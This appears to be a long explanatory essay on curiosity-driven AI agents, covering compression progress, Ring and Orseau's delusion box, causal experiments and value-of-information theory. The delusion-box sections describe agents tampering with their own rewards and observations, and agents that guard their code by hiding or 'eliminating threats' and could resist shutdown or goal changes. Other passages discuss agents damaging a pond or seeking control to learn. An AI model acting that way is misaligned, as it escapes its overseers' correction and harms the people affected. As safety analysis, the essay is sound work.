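The missing-information measure weights every action equally. A boat that knew exactly how the pond behaved when left alone would still have missing information if it didn't know what a tank of fertiliser would do to the pond. If we only wanted to forecast the undisturbed pond well, this would be the wrong measure, and it could give the boat an unnecessary reason to empty the tank.

### Compression progress

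In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposes a curiosity reward for an agent that learns to compress its observations better. The agent stores everything it observes, spends some of its computing time looking for patterns that would let it store the same data in fewer bits, and is rewarded in proportion to the number of bits it saves. This reward can be combined with ordinary rewards, and Schmidhuber thinks it would be especially useful where those are rare.

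Suppose a timer alternately turns the lamp on and off, and the agent has stored 1,000 readings at one bit each. When the agent notices the pattern, it can replace the whole record with a rule a few dozen bits long, saving more than 900 bits. After that it can save almost nothing more, so the lamp becomes boring.

Schmidhuber points out that a dark room and a screen full of white noise are both boring on this account. The agent can already describe the darkness briefly, and it will never find a shorter description of the noise. His agent therefore avoids both the dark room, where an agent rewarded for accurate prediction would stay, and the noise, which an agent rewarded for entropy would seek. The idea developed through earlier systems he lists, which rewarded prediction errors in 1990, improvements in the predictor in 1991, and the divergence between the agent's prior and posterior in 1995.

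Compression progress can still give an agent reasons to change the world. Schmidhuber defines curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" regular data whose patterns the agent has not yet learned. Including creation makes sense because his theory is meant to explain composers as well as physicists. But the agent has no special reason to prefer patterns that were there before it arrived. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber also says the patterns should be "quickly learnable". A living pond may take decades to understand, and an agent might make faster progress by clearing the pond and using the space for a series of simpler systems.

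The reward also depends on how much data a pattern explains. If the agent had stored 10,000 readings of the lamp before noticing the pattern, the same discovery would have saved ten times as many bits. An agent that planned ahead might therefore get more reward by producing a lot of data that it expected to compress later. KL-KSA has no such incentive, because repeating a fact doesn't increase the reward for learning it.

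Whether such an agent would be destructive in practice would depend on what else it could learn and how easily. But Schmidhuber's case for building in curiosity rests on his assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help, and he acknowledges that he ignores the possibility that curiosity might be harmful.

### The delusion box

In the examples so far, the agents have tampered with lamps, dice and ponds, but they could also tamper with their own senses. Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device they call a delusion box.

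The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Every observation passes through the box. At each step the agent acts on the inner environment and gives the box a program that turns the real observation into the one the agent will receive. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think the box probably does. They then ask what four ideal agents would do, all of which work like AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser, except that they have different goals and count future results differently.

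The reinforcement-learning agent's goal is to get rewards, which range from 0 to 1 and arrive as part of its observations. If there is a box, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if P is above 1/(2 − r), and may also use it at a lower P. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

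The goal-seeking agent wants to achieve a particular goal, and the value of success halves with each step it takes. But it judges success only by its observations, so it can program the box to show the goal as already achieved. If this takes 3 steps and really achieving the goal takes 10, the box is worth trying even if the chance that it exists is only 1 in 128.

For the prediction-seeking agent, the argument depends on how many mistakes it makes while learning. An ideal predictor that gives the true world a prior probability of p makes roughly −log₂ p mistakes, or about 20 if p is one in a million. But if worlds with a box have a combined prior of 1 in 16, the agent makes only about 4 mistakes before working out that it is in one of them. It then programs the box to show it something predictable, and never has to learn about the real world.

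The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its score improves as the combined prior probability of the worlds that fit its observations gets smaller. If it lets the box make up everything it sees, every world with a box produces the same observations, so it can't tell these worlds apart. With the same numbers, the combined probability would never fall below 1 in 16, while studying the real world could eventually bring it close to one in a million, so the agent doesn't keep using the box.

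Ring and Orseau make this last argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. They mostly present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their knowledge-seeker is the early kind that seeks entropy, and the possible worlds they consider are all deterministic. If the box could produce real noise, the same agent might watch it forever.

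The reinforcement-learning agent needs to use the box to replace only its reward, so it can still see the world. The paper compares it to a drug user who can still reason. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### Agents that can lose their code

So far, the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in the world can hurt them. Ring and Orseau then put each agent's code inside the environment, where the agent or something else can change it. An agent whose code changes might stop pursuing its original goal, which makes it mortal in a sense.

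For comparison, they introduce an agent that wants only to keep its original code. It explores a little, because knowing about dangers helps it avoid them, but it can stop too early. If it believed an action would delete its code for one step, it might avoid that action forever, like the agent that never pressed a switch because it feared a shock.

The ideal reinforcement-learning agent becomes this kind of survivor, at least in a simplified case. Once it has set the box to show the maximum reward, it can lose reward only if something changes its code, so it only needs to protect its code. The prediction-seeking agent is similar but has a harder choice, because it needs to know about the outside world to live longer, but looking at it leads to mistakes. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating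 or eliminating threats.

The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because it can't keep learning effectively if something replaces its code, and this danger makes it "somewhat more timorous". But it does more than try to survive. The argument for this uses a similar agent that gets a point whenever an observation differs from its prediction. That agent has to keep its code to get points, but it also has to find observations it failed to predict.

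Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for a general AI. They mean that it would study the real world, as its designers intended, but they don't ask whether the world would be better off. People who wanted to shut the agent down or change its goal would be part of the environment that threatens its code, so it could have a reason to resist them.

### Can an agent fake knowledge?

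Orseau's general explanation to MIRI for these results was that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment." An agent that puts something into the environment already knows what it put there, so it learns nothing from finding it. He was not completely sure, but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, supports him on the delusion box. It implies that if the agent knows how the box transforms its observations, it can't learn more about the inner environment from the transformed observations than from the originals. If the agent presses the switch and has the box always show a lit lamp, its expected information gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0. If the box swaps lit and dark instead, the gain stays at 0.53 bits, because the agent can swap them back.

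The claim is less convincing for other definitions of knowledge. The entropy-seeker could get as much "knowledge" as it wanted by rolling a die, and the agent with the cup could keep creating uncertainty and removing it. Orseau's explanation fails in both cases because the agent causes an event without knowing how it will turn out. So the claim depends on the right definition, and KL-KSA's handles both examples.

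Even with the right definition, the claim is only about whether the agent deceives itself. Someone who cares about the pond wants to know whether the agent would damage it, and an agent can learn real facts by damaging it. The researchers who put pike into Lake 227 didn't fake any data, but the lake still lost its fish.

An agent that can't fool itself may even have more reason to interfere than one that can. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box might need only electricity and a safe place to run, although it could do a lot of harm to get them. A knowledge-seeker can't satisfy itself with a delusion box, so it has to keep looking for things in the outside world that it doesn't understand, and it may be able to understand some of them only by changing them.

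## What an experiment shows that watching cannot

An agent that only watches can learn which things tend to happen together, but often not which of them causes which. Two theories about causes may predict exactly the same observations but different results if someone changes something, so the agent can decide between them by experimenting but not by watching longer.

### Two switches

Suppose a room has two switches that flip on and off by themselves. Each is on half the time, and they are in the same position 80% of the time. The agent sees only occasional snapshots, so it can't tell which switch moves first. It thinks that either the first switch drives the second or the second drives the first, and it considers both equally likely.

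If the first switch drives the second, the first is on half the time and the second matches it 80% of the time. Both are then on in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of snapshots, both are off in another 40%, only the first is on in 10%, and only the second is on in 10%. These percentages are the same if the second switch drives the first, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each hypothesis at one half, however long the agent watches.

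Now the agent holds the first switch on and looks at the second. If the first drives the second, the second will be on with probability 0.8. If the second drives the first, holding the first on does nothing to the second, which will be on with probability 0.5.

Overall, the agent gives the second switch a 0.65 probability of being on, so the expected surprise is 0.93 bits. About 0.86 bits of that is noise, which leaves an expected information gain of about 0.07 bits from one trial.

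One trial provides little evidence. If the second switch is on, the probability that the first drives it rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and if it is off, the probability falls to 0.29. Evidence accumulates over repeated trials, provided the agent waits long enough between them for the second switch to settle again. The expected gain is about 0.74 bits from twenty trials and more than 0.99 bits from a hundred, out of the 1 bit of uncertainty the agent started with.

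To get this evidence, the agent has to override whatever normally moves the first switch. Waiting until the first switch happens to be on isn't enough, because the second is then on 80% of the time under both hypotheses.

Holding the first switch would not be enough if the agent also suspected that a hidden timer drives both. It would have to hold each switch in turn:

| Hypothesis | Second is on when the agent holds the first on | First is on when the agent holds the second on |
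|---|---|---|
| The first drives the second | 80% | 50% |
| The second drives the first | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden timer drives both | 50% | 50% |

### Graphs that fit the same data

Researchers draw hypotheses like these as causal graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, so changing X would change Y in at least some circumstances even if every other variable stayed fixed. The usual theory allows no loops, so no variable can affect itself through other variables.

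A causal graph implies that some variables will be unrelated in the data. Suppose phosphorus feeds a pond's algae and the algae make the water murky. Phosphorus and murkiness will then rise and fall together, but they will be unrelated among days with equal amounts of algae. The same pattern would appear if murkiness affected the algae and the algae affected phosphorus, or if the algae affected both. Graphs that imply the same pattern are called Markov equivalent. Unless something restricts the form of the influences, equivalent graphs can also produce exactly the same data.

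Watching can identify some graphs. Suppose phosphorus and sunlight both feed the algae and are otherwise unrelated. Among days with equal amounts of algae, the darker days will tend to have more phosphorus, because something must have made up for the missing light. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) point out in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that only one graph of three variables implies this pattern, so watching is enough to find both arrows.

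Such cases are a minority. Three variables can form 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes of equivalent graphs. Only four graphs are alone in their class: the one with no arrows, and the three in which two unconnected variables both affect the third. For the other 21, the pattern of related and unrelated variables leaves the direction of at least one arrow open.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between seeing and doing. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that you see X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if you make X happen. If you see that the first of the two switches is on, the probability that the second is on is 0.8 under both hypotheses. If you turn the first switch on yourself, that probability is 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other.

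Watching can even make the worse of two treatments look better. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic whose physicians give treatment A to the oldest 20% of patients and treatment B to everyone else. In one version, A would cure the youngest 40% of patients and B only the youngest 30%. Someone watching would see that nobody on A recovers, while 37.5% of those on B do. But if the clinic gave everyone A, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if it gave everyone B.

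Recording the patients' ages would not fix this comparison, because patients of the same age all get the same treatment. The watcher has no data on how treatment A affects young patients.

Pearl adds a third level, imagining, for questions about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Park and Lee give an example question for each level: What does a symptom tell us about a disease? Will aspirin cure my headache? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

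Answers to higher-level causal questions determine the answers to lower-level ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats observation as an intervention that changes nothing, so anyone who knew the result of every possible intervention would also know what they would see by watching. The reverse is generally not true. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, lower-level data don't settle every higher-level question. Watching therefore usually can't answer every question about interventions, though it may answer some.

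Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose half of all patients recover if they take a pill, and half recover if they don't. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. A randomized trial would produce the same recovery rates in both cases. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even perfect knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each next state does not, in general, answer questions of this third kind, about what would have happened under a different action. An agent could therefore experiment without limit and still be unable to answer some of them.

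### How many experiments it takes

With two switches, it is easy to see which experiments to try. In work they first presented in 2005, Eberhardt and colleagues asked how many experiments it takes to find every causal arrow among N variables.

An experiment here means randomising some of the variables, as if by tossing coins, and then learning exactly which variables are still related. With the switches, one experiment would be a long run of trials. Watching without randomising anything also counts as an experiment.

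Randomising a variable removes the influence of everything that normally affects it, so if another variable still changes along with it, the randomised variable must affect the other. But, as Eberhardt and colleagues note, the experiment also hides what normally affects the randomised variable. If the second switch stays at 50% while the agent holds the first, then either the second affects the first or the two are unrelated. The agent could rule out that they are unrelated only because it had already watched them agree 80% of the time.

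To settle how two variables are related, you need at least two experiments. One must randomise exactly one of the variables. The second must either randomise only the other variable or leave both alone. An experiment that randomises both shows nothing about how they affect each other.

Eberhardt and colleagues proved that for N variables, where N is greater than two, N − 1 experiments are always enough if you can randomise only one variable at a time. In the worst case you need all of them, even if you choose each experiment in light of the earlier results. If you can randomise any number at once, you need at most log₂(N) + 1. For 16 variables, this means 15 experiments if you randomise one variable at a time, 7 if you can randomise up to four, and 5 if there is no limit. For 1,000 variables, removing the limit reduces the number from 999 to 10.

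You can see why by giving each of the 16 variables a different four-digit label made of zeros and ones. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for any pair of variables, at least one of the four experiments randomises one but not the other. In the fifth experiment, you only watch. This is necessary because the first four all randomise the variable labelled 1111, which hides what affects it.

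However, each of those four experiments disturbs eight variables at once, which might do a pond more harm than disturbing them one at a time, so the number of experiments doesn't measure interference.

These results assume that the variables have no hidden common causes and no feedback, that there is no selection bias, and that the data reflect the graph perfectly. A real pond has feedback, because algae block the light they need to grow. The numbers are for the worst case, in which every variable is connected to every other, and prior knowledge can reduce them. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that with hidden common causes, N experiments would be enough when intervening on one variable at a time, and 2 log₂(N) when intervening on many at once.

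### Learning about causes without intervening

A watcher can often learn more than Markov equivalence suggests, because it may know more than which variables are related. But it needs an extra assumption in place of the missing experiment, and that assumption depends on the method.

An accident can sometimes replace an experiment. If lightning occasionally jams the first switch on, a watcher who then looks at the second gets the same 0.07 bits as an agent that held the first switch on. Researchers call this a natural experiment. In a famous example from London in 1854, the physician John Snow compared homes that got their water from two different companies. One company had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, and far fewer of its customers died of cholera. The method assumes that the accident is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Snow had good grounds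 for assuming this because the two companies' pipes often ran down the same streets.

An instrumental variable is an outside influence that changes the cause without fully determining it. Suppose farmers use more fertiliser in warm years, and warmth also helps algae, so comparing years is misleading. Now suppose a lottery gives some farmers cheap fertiliser. If ponds near the winners have 10 more units of phosphorus and 30 more units of algae than ponds near the losers, each unit of phosphorus adds about 3 units of algae. This assumes that the lottery affects the algae only through the phosphorus. If the winners also cut down trees that shaded the ponds, the estimate is wrong. It also assumes that phosphorus has roughly the same effect in every pond. Otherwise, the estimate is an average weighted towards the ponds whose phosphorus the lottery changed most.

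If the agent could film the switches instead of taking snapshots, it might notice that the first always moves a second before the other. Causes come before their effects, so this would rule out the second switch driving the first. But a hidden timer might drive both with different delays, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. The agent can therefore infer causation from time order only if it observes often enough to see which variable changed first and assumes that no common cause reaches one variable earlier than the other.

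The shape of the random variation can also reveal which variable is the cause, though *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that this may work with one kind of noise and not with another. Suppose someone rolls a six-sided die, then tosses a coin and adds one to the result if it lands heads. Whatever the die shows, the total has two equally likely values. But a total of 4 could come from a 3 or a 4, while a total of 7 must come from a 6. If you assume that an effect is its cause plus independent noise, only the die can be the cause. The method fails for straight-line relationships with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, where both directions fit equally well. It also fails for the two switches, because each looks like a copy of the other with the same 20% error rate.

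Changes between settings can help even with the switches. Suppose that in another building the first switch is on 90% of the time, while the second still matches it 80% of the time whether the first is on or off. If the first drives the second, the only difference is how often the first is on. If the second drives the first, then both how often the second is on and how it affects the first must be different. A watcher who assumes that few things change at once will conclude that the first drives the second. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) examines a related method that favors whichever model adapts faster after a change. It found that the correct model adapts faster by a large factor when the change affects the cause.

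Finally, a watcher can read about other people's experiments. It can learn as much from a notebook that records what the second switch did each time someone held the first as it could from doing those trials itself, and language models learn from many such records. But the watcher has to trust the notebook, know which entries describe interventions, and assume that its own switches work like the ones in the notebook.

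All these methods depend on what happens to occur. If nobody has ever put a certain chemical in a pond, there are no accidents or notebooks to learn from, and the watcher can only extrapolate from something similar.

Astronomers can't rearrange stars, but they can learn a lot by comparing huge numbers of them at different ages and by observing natural experiments such as eclipses and exploding stars. Planets are unusually easy to study by watching, because gravity largely determines their motion and little else disturbs them. In 1846, astronomers discovered a hidden cause, the planet Neptune, by working out where an unseen body would have to be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

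But astronomy also relies on experiments. Astronomers identify the elements in a star by comparing its light with light from the same elements in a laboratory, and assume that atoms behave the same way in both places. NASA has also experimented on an asteroid directly. In 2022, it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Astronomers had observed the pair for years but couldn't predict exactly how much the orbit would change, because that depended on how much rock the impact threw off.

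### What an adaptable agent must know

Other results show what an agent must have learned to perform as well as it does. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, after someone has intervened on the environment. The agent knows what the intervention was but cannot practise under the new conditions. The theorem covers interventions on any variable, as well as random mixtures of interventions. If the agent always decides as well as possible, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph, and the probabilities, for everything that affects its success. This holds for almost all environments, except those with finely tuned coincidences.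 If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to keep succeeding when things change, an agent has to know how the immediate causes of success work, then how their causes work, and so on.

In the proof, we infer this knowledge from the points at which the agent's decision changes. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) includes a small example, adapted here to the switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether the second switch is on or off. We tell it that with probability q someone is holding the first switch off, and that otherwise someone is holding the second switch on. If the first switch influences the second, the second is off with probability 0.8q, so the agent should bet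 on "off" once q is above 0.625. If the second influences the first, the second is off with probability 0.5q, and "off" is never the better bet. By offering bets at different values of q, we could find out which switch influences the other, and how strongly.

The original theorem covers only agents whose decisions don't alter the environment they are judged on, which leaves out most cases of interference. Ceriscioli and Mohan's method also works for agents whose decisions do alter it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), they show how to apply their results to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

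Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve many different goals in one environment, including goals with many steps, must have learned a model that predicts what its actions will do. Suppose an action leads to a certain state half the time. If an agent achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal that probability to within about 0.07. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model.

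The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the result doesn't directly cover permanent changes, such as a lake losing all its fish for good.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. Nayebi showed that it is enough for an agent to do well on average, without a guarantee for every goal. He also warned that when an agent can't see everything, good performance alone doesn't let us recover the underlying rules of its world.

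### Whether the agent has to intervene

These theorems are about what a capable agent knows, not how it learned it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions, so to do well they must already understand how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another. They might have learned this from textbooks that report other people's experiments.

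Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. For two related variables like the switches, data from a single setting are not enough without further assumptions, but data from changed settings can be. An AI that must adapt to many changes therefore needs interventions, natural experiments or reliable assumptions, though it doesn't have to carry out the interventions itself.

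Richens and colleagues trained agents in small artificial worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, using records of what happened when actions were chosen at random. The agents learned from what were effectively randomised experiments, but they didn't decide which ones to run. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) instead describes an agent whose curiosity leads it to choose interventions that will reveal causes. The paper reports tests on artificial problems and a robot arm, in settings where the causal relations could change.

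An agent with narrower tasks needs less causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can pursue every goal in a fixed environment perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other, though it would need to know this to adapt to a changed environment. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. Even if designers want an AI to predict what fertiliser would do to a pond, they could give it the records from the Ontario lakes, so it would not have to fertilise the pond.

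## The value of information and the price of finding out

An AI that needs to know how fertiliser affects a pond could read the Ontario records, watch the pond for years, or empty a tank of fertiliser into it. These options differ in how much they would teach it, how much time and money they would take, and how much damage they would do. To choose between them, the AI has to measure all of these on the same scale. KL-KSA can't do this because it counts only bits. Decision analysis, a field that developed in the 1960s around business and engineering problems, measures information by how much it improves a decision.

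### What it is worth to know something

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He thought that attempts to use bits outside communications engineering had mostly failed because bits depend only on probabilities. If you are equally likely to lose all your money on the stock market and to have whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same number of bits.

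Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an uncertain quantity x before you make a decision. The most that this could be worth is

value of information = Σ P(x) × maxₐ U(a, x) − maxₐ Σ P(x) × U(a, x),

where U(a, x) is the expected payoff of action a when the quantity is x. In the part before the minus sign, you learn x and then choose the best action for it. In the part after the minus sign, you have to choose one action for all the possible values of x. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that researchers have variously defined the value of information as the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility, and the highest price you should pay. These agree for someone to whom every extra dollar matters equally.

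Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. If his unit of money is a million dollars, the company thinks its own cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from $0 to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing its own cost would add only about $10,000, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add another $281,000, because the company could then bid just below it. Knowing both would add about $302,000, more than the sum of the two separate values.

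A knowledge-seeker would see little difference between the two facts. Learning the rival bid to the nearest dollar provides about 21 bits and learning the cost provides about 20, because the bid's range is twice as wide. The company, however, would pay 27 times as much to learn the bid as to learn the cost.

Howard points out that the value of clairvoyance is an upper limit on what any study of the same quantity could be worth, so the company shouldn't pay accountants more than $10,000 to estimate its cost. But that limit assumes the accountants only report the cost. If they also found a way to lower it, they could be worth far more.

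### Why free information can't hurt

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a shortage of phosphorus or a shortage of nitrogen holds back a pond's algae. It considers the two equally likely, and a right guess pays 10 points. Before guessing, it can watch the pond for signs that point to the right answer 70% of the time. Each combination of a guess and a sign contributes this much to the agent's expected payoff:

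| | Signs point to phosphorus | Signs point to nitrogen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess phosphorus | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Guess nitrogen | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Without watching, the agent has to pick a row, and either row is worth 5. If it watches, it can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. Watching is therefore worth 2 points if there is no penalty for watching. Choosing separately in each column can never be worse than choosing a row, because the agent could still choose the same row in every column.

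The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. Let u(A, H) be the payoff of act A if hypothesis H is true, and let E be a possible result of looking. An agent that chooses without looking can expect

max_A Σ_H P(H) × u(A, H).

The probability of a hypothesis is the sum of its probabilities in combination with each possible result, so this is the same as

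max_A Σ_E Σ_H P(H and E) × u(A, H).

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result, and can expect

Σ_E max_A Σ_H P(H and E) × u(A, H).

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. The value of looking is therefore a sum of maximums, and the value of not looking is the maximum of the sums. The first is never smaller than the second, so looking is at least as good, and it is strictly better unless some single act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government that may set a different tax rate in each state. The government can't do worse than with a single national rate, because it could always set that rate in every state.

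Others had similar ideas before Good. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved that free knowledge is worth having in expectation, in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell shows that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931 about someone who faces a series of bets.

### Comparing two experiments

Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared one experiment with another. He showed that experiment X is at least as useful as experiment Y to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior, exactly when someone could imitate Y by adding random errors to the results of X.

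Suppose the agent could also fertilise part of the pond, and that this would give the right answer 90% of the time. If the agent reversed the result at random a quarter of the time, it would be right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, the same as when it watches. So if fertilising has no extra drawbacks, no agent has a reason to prefer watching. This applies to KL-KSA too, because adding random errors to a result can't make it more informative.

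Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. Watching a pond shows how it develops when left alone, and fertilising it shows how it responds to fertiliser. You can't get either set of results by adding random error to the other, so which is more useful depends on what you want to know. Interventions therefore don't always rank above watching, even though they can reveal causes that watching can't.

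### When looking changes the thing

Good's proof uses the same probabilities and payoffs whether or not the agent looks. As Ahmed and Salow explain, this means that looking must not affect anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on. It may change the agent's beliefs about those things, which is the reason for looking. It must also take no money, time or other resources, and the agent must not miss any opportunities by doing it. Watching a pond with a camera comes close to meeting these conditions, but adding fertiliser to the pond does not.

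Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the pond is short of phosphorus, so its guess is worth 8 points. A free test would reveal for certain which nutrient was short, but it would also stir up so much mud that afterwards the pond would be equally likely to be short of either. If the agent has to guess about the pond as it is after the test, its guess is then worth only 5 points, so it is 3 points worse off despite getting perfectly accurate information for free. A knowledge-seeker that cared only about the pond's original state would gain 0.72 bits from the same test and would want to run it.

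The harm can also come from what the agent knows afterwards. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography because they enjoy suspense. Reading a plot summary would ruin the novel for them, even though the novel itself would be the same. In another example, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and puts a dollar in that one. You can then read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. You can expect to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents on average if you read it, because you will follow it. This analysis assumes causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would cause.

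Wheeler describes a traditional Bayesian view in which supposed exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden downside to learning, which should be made explicit and weighed. This is good advice for someone studying a pond, but an agent can follow it only if it knows about the damage its investigation causes and has a reason to count it.

Other exceptions can arise even when looking changes nothing. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, which you can read only to within one position either way. For 60 cents, you may bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and you get a dollar if you are right. If the hand is at 53, you will see that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you will bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so you would do better not to look. The example assumes you can't tell exactly what evidence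 you have received, because otherwise you could work out the position. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this assumption.

Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's theorem to agents who are unsure what they have observed. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that it doesn't extend in the same way to agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On their advice, looking is worthwhile when it helps you do that.

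### The value of control

An agent that can change a quantity may not need to know what it was. The value of control is how much better the agent expects to do if it can set x itself:

value of control = maxₓ maxₐ U(a, x) − maxₐ Σ P(x) × U(a, x).

Controlling x is worth at least as much as knowing it, as long as setting x is free and has no side effects. Someone who controls x can choose the value that suits them best instead of adapting to whatever value chance produces.

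Howard calculated what it was worth to know each quantity in his bidding problem. Under the same assumptions, we can also calculate what it would be worth to set them:

| Quantity | Value of knowing it | Value of setting it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cost | $10,000 | $219,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | $281,000 | $1,219,000 |

If the company could reduce its cost to zero, it would bid $1 million and expect a profit of $500,000. If it could set the lowest rival bid at $2 million, it would bid just below that and expect a profit of $1.5 million. The formula includes no penalty for rigging a rival's bid unless the company counts the risk of prison as a loss.

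An agent with a practical goal can intervene either to learn about the world or to control it. An AI that needs a pond to be clear might find it easier to clear the pond than to find out whether it is already clear. Giving it excellent cameras and all the records it wanted would remove its reason to experiment, but it might still want to control the pond.

Some learning agents seek control for its own sake. Hafner and colleagues distinguish information gain from empowerment, which rewards an agent for having more influence over its future inputs. In the room with the lamp, KL-KSA has less and less reason to use the switch as it learns how the switch works. An agent rewarded for empowerment would still have a reason to keep the switch working and within reach.

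### Paying for an experiment

Now suppose the agent with the pond loses 0.5 points if it watches and c points if it experiments. Without any evidence, it can expect 5 points from guessing. If it watches first, it can expect 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, and if it experiments first, it can expect 9 − c. It will therefore choose the experiment over watching only if c is below 2.5.

A pure knowledge-seeker would compare watching and the experiment by expected information gain, which is about 0.12 bits for watching and 0.53 bits for the experiment. It would choose the experiment whether c is 2 or 2,000, unless incurring c would reduce what it can learn later.

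For the agent that wants points, the decision to experiment depends on what c includes. Suppose the fertiliser would kill fish worth 100 points to the people who live by the pond, but the agent counts only the price of the fertiliser, which is 1 point. It will run the experiment. If its designers want it to consider the fish, they have to include the loss of the fish in c.

The choice also depends on how much a right guess is worth. If a right guess earned 10,000 points instead of 10, the experiment would be better than watching as long as it lost the agent less than about 2,000 points. An agent that wants knowledge only as a means might therefore accept a lot of damage to learn something, if its use for that knowledge is important enough.

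Being able to watch repeatedly makes the experiment less attractive. *The Value of Sequential Information* points out that when you can buy observations one at a time, an early one is worth more than it would be alone, because it also helps you decide whether to buy another. If each look costs the agent 0.5 points and errors are independent between looks, a second look is useless if it is the last, since it can at most cancel out the first, but it is worth taking if a third might follow. The agent's best plan is to keep looking until one answer is ahead by two, as it was for the agent listening for the tiger. This takes about 3.4 looks on average and gives the right answer 84% of the time, for an expected payoff of 6.72 points after costs. The experiment is now worth choosing only if it costs less than about 2.28 points.

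This works only because each observation adds something new. An agent could take a thousand snapshots of the two linked switches and learn nothing about which one drives the other.

### Why having more options can't reduce learning

We can prove a simple point about any agent that wants as much information as possible. Let W be the set of all plans in which the agent only watches, and let Π be the set of all the plans it could carry out, including those in W. Let G(π) be the total information the agent expects from plan π by the end of its horizon. Because Π contains everything in W,

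max G(π) over all plans in Π ≥ max G(π) over the plans in W.

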